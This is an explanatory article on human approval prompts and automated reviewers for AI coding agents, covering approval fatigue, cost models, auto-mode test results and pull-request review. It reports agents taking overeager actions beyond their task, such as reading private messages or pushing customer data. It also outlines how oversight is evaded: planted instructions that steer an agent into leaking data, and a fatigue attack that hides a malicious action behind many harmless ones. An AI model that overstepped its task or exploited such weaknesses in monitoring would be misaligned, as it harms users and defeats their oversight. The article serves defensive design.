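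All of these findings rest on self-reports about the previous month. People may not remember a click that took a second, and few like to describe themselves as careless, so the true figures could be higher. The sample also isn't random, because Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Almost two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Strict screening was sensible for a paid survey that bots can fill in, but it may have removed some genuine answers, including those of people who do everything quickly. The comparisons between groups are therefore more useful than the exact percentages. Wu and colleagues list the claim that approval gets worse over a session as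 a hypothesis for future studies.

Developers who inspect diffs, line-by-line views of what has changed, were less likely to approve four types of action without careful review, including access to customers' personal data and changes to CI or production settings. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The link did not extend to internet and connected-tool access, possibly because a request to call an outside service or post a comment usually comes without a diff.

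## How many approvals to ask for

Most approval prompts are for actions the developer is happy to allow. Each prompt still takes some of her time and may make her less attentive to the next one, so agents can ask too often as well as too rarely.

### When a single prompt is worth its cost

Suppose the agent is about to act, and the harness can either ask the developer or let the action run. Let p be the chance that she wouldn't want the action, L the loss if it goes through, d the chance that she catches an unwanted action when asked, and c the cost of asking, with L and c both in units of time. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With a prompt, she stops a share d of the unwanted actions, which reduces the expected loss to p × L × (1 − d), but she pays c every time. The harness should therefore ask when

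```
p × L × d > c
```

Decision theorists call this a value-of-information problem. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a similar rule for deciding when an agent should ask its user a clarifying question.

The benefit of a prompt varies enormously between actions. In these two examples, the probability p that an action is unwanted and the repair time L are illustrative guesses, while d = 0.17 is roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused early in a session. Suppose an agent is about to force-push a shared branch, with a 1% chance that the push is unwanted and 40 hours of repair work for colleagues if it is. The expected loss is 24 minutes, and a prompt saves 17% of that, or about 4 minutes. If the agent is instead about to push to its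 own branch, with a 0.01% chance that the push is unwanted and half an hour of repair if it is, a prompt saves about 0.03 seconds.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions that an agent proposed. With a plain prompt, the median decision took 16.3 seconds. At that speed, the force-push prompt saves about 15 times as much time as it takes, while the routine-push prompt takes about 500 times as much time as it saves. Both conclusions would hold even if the guesses were badly wrong. If p were ten times lower for the force-push, the prompt would still save about 24 seconds. If p were a hundred times higher for the routine push, the prompt would save only 3 seconds.

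A larger c could change the answer, though. Sixteen seconds covers reading and deciding, but not getting back into the work that the prompt interrupted. If that took five minutes, even the force-push prompt would take more time than it saved. A request that can wait until the developer next pauses therefore takes much less of her time than one that breaks her concentration.

The simple rule also leaves out the time lost when someone refuses a useful action. Volunteers with the plain prompt refused 8.3% of the harmless actions. If each wrong refusal took five minutes to sort out, that would add about 25 seconds to the average prompt, which is longer than the decision itself takes. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of prompts, so less time is probably lost in ordinary work.

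A prompt can pass this test and still be a poor safeguard, because the test compares asking only with letting the action run. The force-push prompt prevents only 4 of the 24 minutes of expected loss. Refusing the action, or having something else check it, may do much better. Repair time is also a poor measure of L for some of the actions that fail the earlier tests of reversibility and effect on others. For example, if the agent leaks customers' addresses, most of the harm falls on the customers.

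### What one prompt costs the next

The rule treats d as fixed, but each prompt may lower d for later prompts. *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, a computer security paper, describes every unnecessary prompt as a negative externality, a harm to someone other than the person who causes it.

An approval prompt may lose more time than it takes to answer. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate was about 12 percentage points lower after 50 or more prompts than early in a session. If the prompts caused the whole decline, and it was even over the first 50, each prompt lowered d by about 0.24 percentage points. Suppose ten force-pushes like the one above come later in the session, each with an expected loss of 24 minutes. One routine prompt before them then adds about 35 seconds of expected loss from missed catches, roughly twice the time it takes to answer.

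This is a reason to ask only where p × L is high. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking in their responses. All three companies sell agents, but the arithmetic holds whatever their motives.

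### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan, an independent researcher, put this feedback into a simulation in June 2026. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest, which means that it sends them to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability depends on how many actions she has already had to review:

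```
r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))
```

Here l is the number of actions the guard has sent her so far, and r(l) is the chance that she catches a dangerous one. C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. The slope is the reliability she loses with each further review, and r_min is her minimum reliability. Turan set the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With C = 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Her reliability falls to 60% after 45 reviews and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65.

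A dangerous action can get through because the guard doesn't escalate it, or because the guard escalates so many actions that the reviewer is tired by the time she sees it and misses it. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions the guard should escalate to let the least danger through.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the guard escalates everything |
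| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about fewer actions makes this hypothetical team safer. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sends 64% of actions to the reviewer and lets 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action goes to the reviewer.

The simulation had no human reviewers. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, deliberately including many hard cases, and assumed the shape of the fatigue curve without fitting it to anyone's behaviour. Turan acknowledges that asking about everything does worse largely because of that assumption. The labels are also debatable. Turan had a language model judge the same actions as three personas, including a cautious reviewer and a pragmatic one, and they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Because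 the raters weren't people, this figure is weak evidence of how much people would agree.

The 64% isn't a target for a real team. In Turan's set, 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, far more than a developer would meet, so a good policy had to escalate a lot. The number of actions matters too. If there were only 25, the same reviewer would catch every dangerous one, and the guard should escalate them all. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers were far from perfect.

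The simulation is more useful for showing how an attacker could exploit fatigue. Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy, so asking less often delays this attack but doesn't prevent it.

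### Two hundred prompts or ten

The measured catch rates allow a simpler calculation. Suppose a developer answers 200 prompts in one long session, and one of them, at a random position, is for a dangerous push. The number is high but not absurd, since Anthropic says permission prompts ask developers for "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. The rates from Anthropic's experiment, simplified to a single step, give her a catch rate of 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. The push has a one-in-four chance of landing among the first 50 prompts and a three-in-four chance of landing later. The developer catches it about 8% of the time:

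```
(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%
```

If only the ten outward-facing actions bring up a prompt, she sees the dangerous push early in the session and catches it about 17% of the time. That is twice her catch rate when more actions prompt her, but she still misses the push most of the time. At 16 seconds per prompt, she also spends less than 3 minutes answering instead of 54.

Even the doubling depends on choosing the right ten actions, because she catches none of the dangerous ones among the 190 that now run without a prompt. If fewer than about 47% of the dangerous actions are among those ten, she catches fewer of them than she did with 200 prompts. Outward-facing actions are a sensible choice because they are hard to undo, but a command that deletes her own uncommitted work would then run without a prompt.

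A team could also cap the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited agents to one to three questions per task in customer service and online shopping. This cut the demand on users' attention by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the score they got with unlimited questions. The attention measure counts every question and gives extra weight to those that are hard to read or whose answers the agent could have found itself. An adaptation of Dong and colleagues' rule used slightly more attention than no limit at all, which is a reason to be wary of letting an agent estimate the value of its own questions as it goes.

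Language models played the users in these tests, though, and the questions were about preferences such as a shopper's size. The researchers exempted mandatory confirmations from the budget and let the agent continue without an answer once the budget ran out. That default would be wrong for a push to a stranger's repository, because an agent could use up its questions on trivia and then publish anything without approval. A cap on approval prompts is safe only if the harness refuses or holds any action that still needs approval after the cap is reached.

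### Better prompts and a second check

When there are fewer prompts, each one can include more information. Hossain and colleagues compared the plain prompt with three displays that gave more detail. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse. The best display repeated the user's original restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

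People with the plain prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions, compared with 24.2% for people with the best display. The median decision with the best display took 33.2 seconds, about 17 seconds longer than with the plain prompt. By the same rule, the extra time is worthwhile when p × L is more than about 55 seconds. The force-push above, at 24 minutes, is well over that threshold, while the routine push, at 0.18 seconds, is far below it. A team should therefore reserve this more detailed display for the few actions that could do serious harm.

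Most of the improvement seems to come from giving people the relevant facts, however the prompt arranges them. People who used a plain chronological log of the agent's steps, with the same information as the best display, approved 32.5% of the unsafe actions. The difference between the log and the best display could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each. Better information also made people more cautious about harmless requests, which they approved 85.8% of the time with the best display and 91.7% with the plain prompt.

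These catch rates are too high to apply to a working developer, because half of the proposals in the study were malicious and the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Nobody has shown that a better prompt would raise the 17% catch rate in the same proportion, but if it did, the rate would reach about 29%. A second check that caught half of what the developer missed would raise the total from 17% to about 58%, and both together would raise it to about 64%. The second check's rate is invented for the example, but any check with a similar rate would help more than removing the other 190 prompts did.

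Cutting the number of prompts on its own can weaken oversight. In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but they blocked less of what the agent did beyond its task.

### The curve nobody has measured

All these calculations depend on how the catch rate changes with the number of prompts, which nobody has measured for outward-facing actions. Turan's curve is flat, then falls in a straight line. Turan builds on *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), in which Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues assumed that people improve while they warm up and then decline. In the browser game on scalex.dev, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and more towards the end, which fits that shape. But the clock was also running out by then, so they may have been hurrying rather than tiring.

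Medicine has better data. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than a million reminders that 112 clinicians received from a patient-records system in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Their total number of patients made no clear difference, and they didn't become less responsive to new reminders over the following months. If approval prompts worked the same way, ten prompts during one bug fix would do more damage than ten spread over a day, and a team should start by removing repeated questions. However, accepting a reminder isn't the same as making the right decision, and the study compared different clinicians instead of varying what each one saw.

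The closest evidence from software is *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest. But the agents may have improved over those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so the rise doesn't show that reviewers missed more faults.

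In *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON, Sabri instead proposes measuring what operators catch. Before approving an action, the operator types what she expects it to do, and the researchers compare her prediction with what happens. They count how often she catches planted misbehaviour and how often she objects to a clean request.

A study of pushes could recruit developers working on their own projects and ask each to approve or reject one simulated push that appears to include a customer file but sends nothing. The researchers would show it after, say, 5, 20, 50, 100 or 200 real prompts, choosing the number at random for each developer. To reliably tell a catch rate of 17% from one of 5%, they would need about 100 developers for each number of prompts, or 500 in all. Anthropic hired more than twice that many people for its experiment.

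## Standing rules and automated reviewers in place of the person

If a team shows its developers fewer prompts, something else has to decide on the actions they no longer review. A standing rule, set in advance, allows a class of actions, refuses it or sends it to a person. An automated reviewer, such as the one in auto mode, judges each action as the agent proposes it. Rules work well when the answer is always the same, as with a force-push to `main`. A reviewer can consider what a push contains and what the developer asked for, but it sometimes misjudges them.

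### Rules that mostly said "ask"

The best evidence on standing rules comes from Yan's August 2026 study, in which 113 people supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people answered a prompt for every action. For another 44, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, so that 8 ran automatically and 10 brought up a prompt. The other 35 wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

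| | Prompt for every action | Model chooses what to ask | User's own rules |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| People who approved a public post, out of those asked | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |

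After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan found that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than prompting for every action (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-sorted design, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little because most left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, people had approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions, along with 11 that the tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask".

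It's less clear why people who had written rules approved more than people who hadn't. Some of the difference comes from who saw the prompts, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it. That can't be the whole explanation, because more unrequested actions ran in this group even after counting everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't test that idea, but the people who wrote rules reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups did.

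The participants weren't developers, nothing real was at stake, and the four categories were much broader than a coding agent's rules need to be. Yan also worked alone and without an ethics board. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers after random assignment had ended, to even up the groups. These late recruits don't seem to have caused the gap between rules and prompts, because it was larger among the people assigned at random, at 25.0 points, though only 16 of those people had written rules.

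A developer can write much narrower rules than "ask before sending or publishing". She can block force-pushes to `main` and allow one test command, and she won't be prompted about either. In Claude Code, a deny rule applies in every mode. When a boundary must hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule over telling the agent "don't push", because the harness may drop that message when it shortens a long session, as happened to Yue's instruction about her inbox. An "ask" rule only makes sense where the developer's answer is likely to vary, and it protects her no better than the prompt it triggers.

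### What auto mode checks

Claude Code's auto mode first checks an action against the developer's own rules, and a matching rule usually decides whether it runs. Of the remaining actions, file reads and ordinary edits inside the project go ahead. Most others, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a second model for review, currently Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Auto mode suspends very broad allow-rules, such as one for every command that begins with `python`, so that they don't let commands skip this review.

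In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, this reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it then reasons about the same evidence before deciding. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a capable agent could use them to argue it into approving something. A separate check scans web pages, files and other material for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

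The reviewer has more than 20 built-in rules, which cover irreversible damage, data leaks, weakened security, code and services the agent has no reason to trust, and actions that bypass review or affect other people. A specific request from the user overrides most of these rules, but never the one against data exfiltration.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue, usually without interrupting anyone. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the next action. In an unattended run, Claude Code has nobody to ask, so it doesn't execute the blocked action. Claude Code also blocks an action if the reviewer doesn't return a verdict.

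The results from Yan's model-sorted group are a reason to prefer blocking to asking. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the person, but people then approved 46.1% of them. Auto mode makes detecting a dangerous action more useful because the agent can't proceed on a quick click. But after three blocks in a row, auto mode goes back to prompting, which makes a quick approval possible again when the agent may already be going wrong.

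Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an optional research preview on the Team plan and still recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. A project's own settings can't put a developer into auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data still start in Manual mode.

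### How often it gets an action wrong

Anthropic's March tests compared the quick first stage with the complete reviewer.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from real work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 from real work | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the reviewer much less disruptive but somewhat less safe. Of 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block about 17, while the complete reviewer would block fewer than one on average. But the complete reviewer misses more than twice as many overeager actions and three times as many leaks than the first stage alone would. Anthropic could have chosen a stricter setting, but users who saw 17 wrong refusals in an afternoon would probably have turned the reviewer off.

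The 17% figure represents about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. The synthetic leaks give a more precise figure and are closer to outward-facing actions, since they included pushes to untrusted repositories. But their designers meant them to be leaks, and a customer file accidentally included in a bug fix bound for the usual repository looks much more like normal work.

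Even if a reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be false alarms, because harmless actions are so common. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 83% of those, it would block nearly five harmless actions for every dangerous one. A developer who sees mostly mistaken blocks might get used to approving retries, just as people get used to approving prompts.

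In August, Anthropic reported a test in which it inserted dangerous commands into paid testers' prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), while the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode's block rate also stayed the same however long the session had lasted, which is an advantage over a person regardless of the exact percentages.

The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval, but the flagging alone could produce this gap. Suppose there were 1,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each did serious harm. The safety systems flag all 20, plus 150 harmless sessions with manual approval and 400 harmless ones in auto mode, perhaps because blocked commands look suspicious. The harmful share of flagged sessions would then be 10 of 160 (6.3%) with manual approval and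 10 of 410 (2.4%) in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode wasn't yet the default during these sessions, and they may have given their agents different work in each mode. If they used auto mode for longer and riskier tasks, the comparison would understate its benefit. Randomly assigning users to the two modes would remove this uncertainty, and Anthropic is one of the few organizations that could do it.

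### Outside tests and OpenAI's reviewer

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, reported worse results than Anthropic's own test. The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scale or risk of the action wasn't. Auto mode missed most of the unsafe actions that followed, even among those its reviewer had examined. It also blocked a much larger share of safe actions than in Anthropic's test. The researchers chose the requests to be difficult, and they say their results don't contradict Anthropic's. They tested an early version in April, so the current one may do better. Still, a busy developer can easily write a request of this kind, such as "clean up old branches".

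*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared auto mode with several other automated approvers on tasks where an agent could do harm while carrying out a reasonable request. Compared with no approval, auto mode cut the share of tasks that ended in harm by about a quarter, and the researchers' own system, Caper, cut it by about two-thirds. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper and kept the same models, harm fell by about a third. The researchers were testing their own system, and they ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so the results may not match what Claude Code users get.

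Caper instead runs a command before approving it. It saves the state of a sandbox with no network access, runs the command there and gives a second model a short report of what happened. If that model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state. This suits a command that might delete files, but it isn't enough for a push, because restoring the sandbox doesn't remove anything from GitHub. A trial run with the network off can still show where the command tried to connect and which files it read, which could help the reviewer decide whether to allow the real push. Wu and colleagues also recommend human review for high-stakes actions.

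In one of the other tests that Anthropic paid for or arranged, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo passed some of the successful attacks to Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it hadn't just memorized the examples. Because Apollo built the attacks to find failures, the 7% doesn't predict how often the reviewer fails in ordinary work.

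In the Trajectory Labs test of planted instructions, no attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, since only about one attack in 1,100 had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Willison wrote that he would like to see more independent confirmation. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are stronger evidence that a reviewer can help. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review, although part of the reduction may come from Codex's sandbox in that mode. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

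Auto-review only considers requests to leave the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its effect at OpenAI with 10,000 agent actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests. Reviewing only requests to leave the sandbox isn't much of a drawback for outward-facing actions, because a push needs the network and so has to leave the sandbox.

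OpenAI also reports that Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories, including secret leaks and uploads. It approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. OpenAI presents the last figure as a measure of usability, which is fair, but if those users were approving requests without checking them, some of Auto-review's approvals repeat their mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer, and they don't claim that it protects against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

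### What a person adds to the reviewer

The tester experiment also shows what would happen if an action needed approval from both the person and the reviewer. Anthropic reported how many commands each blocked alone, and the remaining numbers can be calculated from those.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
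| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through. The reviewer and testers together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Catching those six would have required more than a thousand people to keep answering prompts throughout their sessions.

If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses. They caught six, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked. Some commands were apparently hard for both. Six catches are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so the 116 misses may be a few commands repeated many times.

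A second check therefore reduces the time a prompt can save. The force-push in the earlier example had an expected loss of 24 minutes, so a prompt was easily worth the 16 seconds it took to answer. If a reviewer that misses 17% of unwanted actions has already checked the push, the expected loss falls to about 4 minutes. A person who catches 5% of what remains saves about 13 seconds, slightly less than the prompt takes. If she catches a third of it, she saves about 80 seconds, and the prompt is worthwhile again unless it breaks her concentration.

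### What the developer knows about a push

The 5% probably understates what a developer could add for outward-facing actions. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, and Anthropic had chosen clearly dangerous commands. A tester had no private knowledge that could reveal a danger the reviewer had missed. A developer whose agent is pushing her own work may know that `test/customers.csv` contains real addresses, that the fix reveals a security flaw the company hasn't announced, or that a colleague is halfway through a release on the same branch. These facts may not appear in the conversation or the command.

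Auto mode's reviewer may mistake a public repository for a private one, while the developer may know it's public because she made it public herself. She may also know that the date library's maintainers don't accept changes written by agents. In such cases her answer provides information the reviewer lacks, and a better model wouldn't remove the need to ask her.

People seem to react to publication when a prompt describes it plainly. Yan's participants who answered a prompt for every action approved the public post about the user's travel plans less often than any other unrequested action, and 27 of 34 refused it. That prompt stated in ordinary words that the assistant would post publicly. But a developer who sees only `git push origin delivery-date` may have all the knowledge she needs and still not connect it with the file in the commit.

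The automated reviewer can relate a push to a command from two hours earlier, which the developer may never have looked at, and it checks the fiftieth push as carefully as the first. The developer can also give it some of her knowledge in advance. Anthropic lets users describe in ordinary sentences, as they would for a new engineer, which repositories they trust, where sensitive data is held and who may see it. One sentence saying that a repository is public improves the review of every later push to it. The unannounced security flaw is harder to cover this way, because it came up only this week and she has to remember to mention it.

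### Reasons to keep a person

Vendors ran or commissioned most of the favourable tests. The independent tests so far have used deliberately difficult tasks, so nobody outside the companies has measured how these reviewers perform on ordinary pushes and pull requests. The independent results show that auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has expressed the request. They don't show that auto mode is worse than a developer clicking through prompts, since neither team compared it with people.

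Misread consent lay behind most of the automated reviewer's misses that Anthropic examined. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This kind of error is the most troublesome because a second model has to interpret the same words as the first. If a developer tells an agent to "clean up the PR", a short question to her would settle what she meant.

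Replacing the person can also make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. If the customers' addresses reach a public repository after the developer clicked Allow, her team knows that she made the decision. If the automated reviewer allowed the push, GitHub still records it under her account, but no person decided to send the file. This argument for human confirmation is weaker when she is answering her sixtieth prompt of the day, because blaming her for that click wouldn't make the next one more careful. A team can assign responsibility in other ways, for example by naming someone to manage the reviewer's settings and check a log of what it allowed.

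A shared reviewer can also repeat one mistake across many teams. Sessions that use the same reviewer and settings are likely to go wrong in the same place, whereas different developers may overlook different things. The vendor can also change the reviewer's behaviour for everyone at once, as Anthropic did in July when it began to allow direct pushes to `main`.

Anthropic doesn't recommend leaving everything to auto mode. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, in the same post that reported the testers' 13.6%, it advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the testers' result if reviewing means studying one important change with the relevant facts at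 hand, because the experiment measured people who met a single bad command among routine prompts in a system they didn't care about.

A team that follows this advice may lose the automated review when it brings the person back. Claude Code lets the team add "ask" rules that require a prompt before `git push` or `gh pr create`, even in auto mode. These rules match only the command as written, so they don't cover every push. Claude Code also applies them before the automated reviewer and stops at the first step that settles an action. From Anthropic's description of this order, a developer's approval appears to send the push without the reviewer's check. The team would then have replaced the stronger check with the weaker one for the actions that worried it most. To keep an automated check as well as the prompt, it needs one that runs even after the developer approves, such as a scan for secrets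 and customer data on the server that receives the push.

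## Reviewing the pull request instead of the action

Besides scanning a push, the server that receives it can keep the change out of `main` until a person has reviewed it. The agent then pushes to its own branch without asking and opens a draft pull request, which GitHub won't merge until someone marks it as ready. The developer's team makes one decision about the finished fix instead of many about the steps towards it.

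### What has to be in place

A separate identity lets GitHub treat the agent differently from the developer. According to GitHub, Copilot's cloud agent signs its commits as Copilot and names the developer who requested the work as co-author. Each commit message links to the session log. An agent on a laptop usually pushes with the developer's token, so GitHub can't distinguish the two. If the team requires an approval, a colleague still has to give it, because GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. But the agent could use the token to approve a colleague's pull request in the developer's name.

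Branch protection has to cover the agent too. A rule that exempts the developer also exempts any agent that holds her token.

The required reviewer should be someone other than the person who set the task, since a mistake may have started with that person's instructions. GitHub already requires this for Copilot. However, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, available since September, that counts Copilot's approval towards the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain files, such as documentation. The announcement mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote, so a developer may be able to merge the agent's work without a second person reviewing it.

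Holding CI until someone approves it makes review safer but slower. The reviewer first checks, without CI results, that the code is safe to run. She then starts the workflows and comes back later to judge the change itself. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledged this delay in March and let administrators turn off the approval requirement. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or access its secrets. A team whose tests need neither can turn off the requirement at little risk.

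GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub's CI service, also checks the agent's work before the pull request opens. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it. When the agent asks to open a pull request, the system only records the request. After the agent stops, other programs check that the workflow's author allowed this kind of action, enforce a limit on the number of actions, and remove secrets and unwanted content such as links.

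A model also looks for planted instructions, leaked credentials and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, nothing goes out if this check finds a threat or fails to run. By default, the check uses the same AI engine as the agent, so both may miss the same threats, but a team can choose another engine or add its own scanner. A separate job with write permission then applies the agent's commits to a new branch and opens the pull request.

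GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists further default limits. The agent can open one pull request per run, with at most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes of changes, and it can't override the draft setting. The system refuses changes to dependency lists, CI configuration and agent instruction files. A team can configure the system to open an issue instead, so that a person decides whether to apply those changes.

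The commit with the customers' addresses might still get through. Addresses aren't credentials or malicious code, and 4,812 rows of about 80 characters come to less than 400 kilobytes. The workflow's author could stop the file by allowing changes only under `src/`, and the system would then refuse the whole pull request.

### What the reviewer gains

An approval prompt interrupts the developer in the middle of a task and covers a single step. The agent opens a pull request after it has finished, so it isn't waiting while she completes her own work. The pull request shows every changed line and lists `test/customers.csv` with 4,812 additions. Once CI has run, she also knows whether the tests pass. If she isn't sure about the fix, she can run it herself or ask a colleague.

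Reviewers can take hours to respond. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, some by people and the rest by five agents. For four of the agents, the median wait for a first human review was between one and four hours. For Claude Code it was 12.6 hours, probably because its pull requests were larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 61 to 96 for the others.

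Reviewing a pull request also takes more effort than answering one prompt. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A review can still be worth the effort if it replaces dozens of prompts, but it moves work from the person who started the agent to her colleagues.

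The team also has to make the review compulsory. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests in a sample of public projects had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards the rate for human pull requests, about 14%.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Reviewers may tire of agents' pull requests just as developers tire of confirmation prompts. Yu and colleagues looked for this fatigue in AIDev, a large public collection of pull requests by coding agents. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed ten or more agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. These reviewers had written 11,429 reviews over about seven months, mostly in 2025.

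| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reviews that approved, early against late period for each reviewer | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved, first against last tenth of reviews | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes, first against last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review, first against last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
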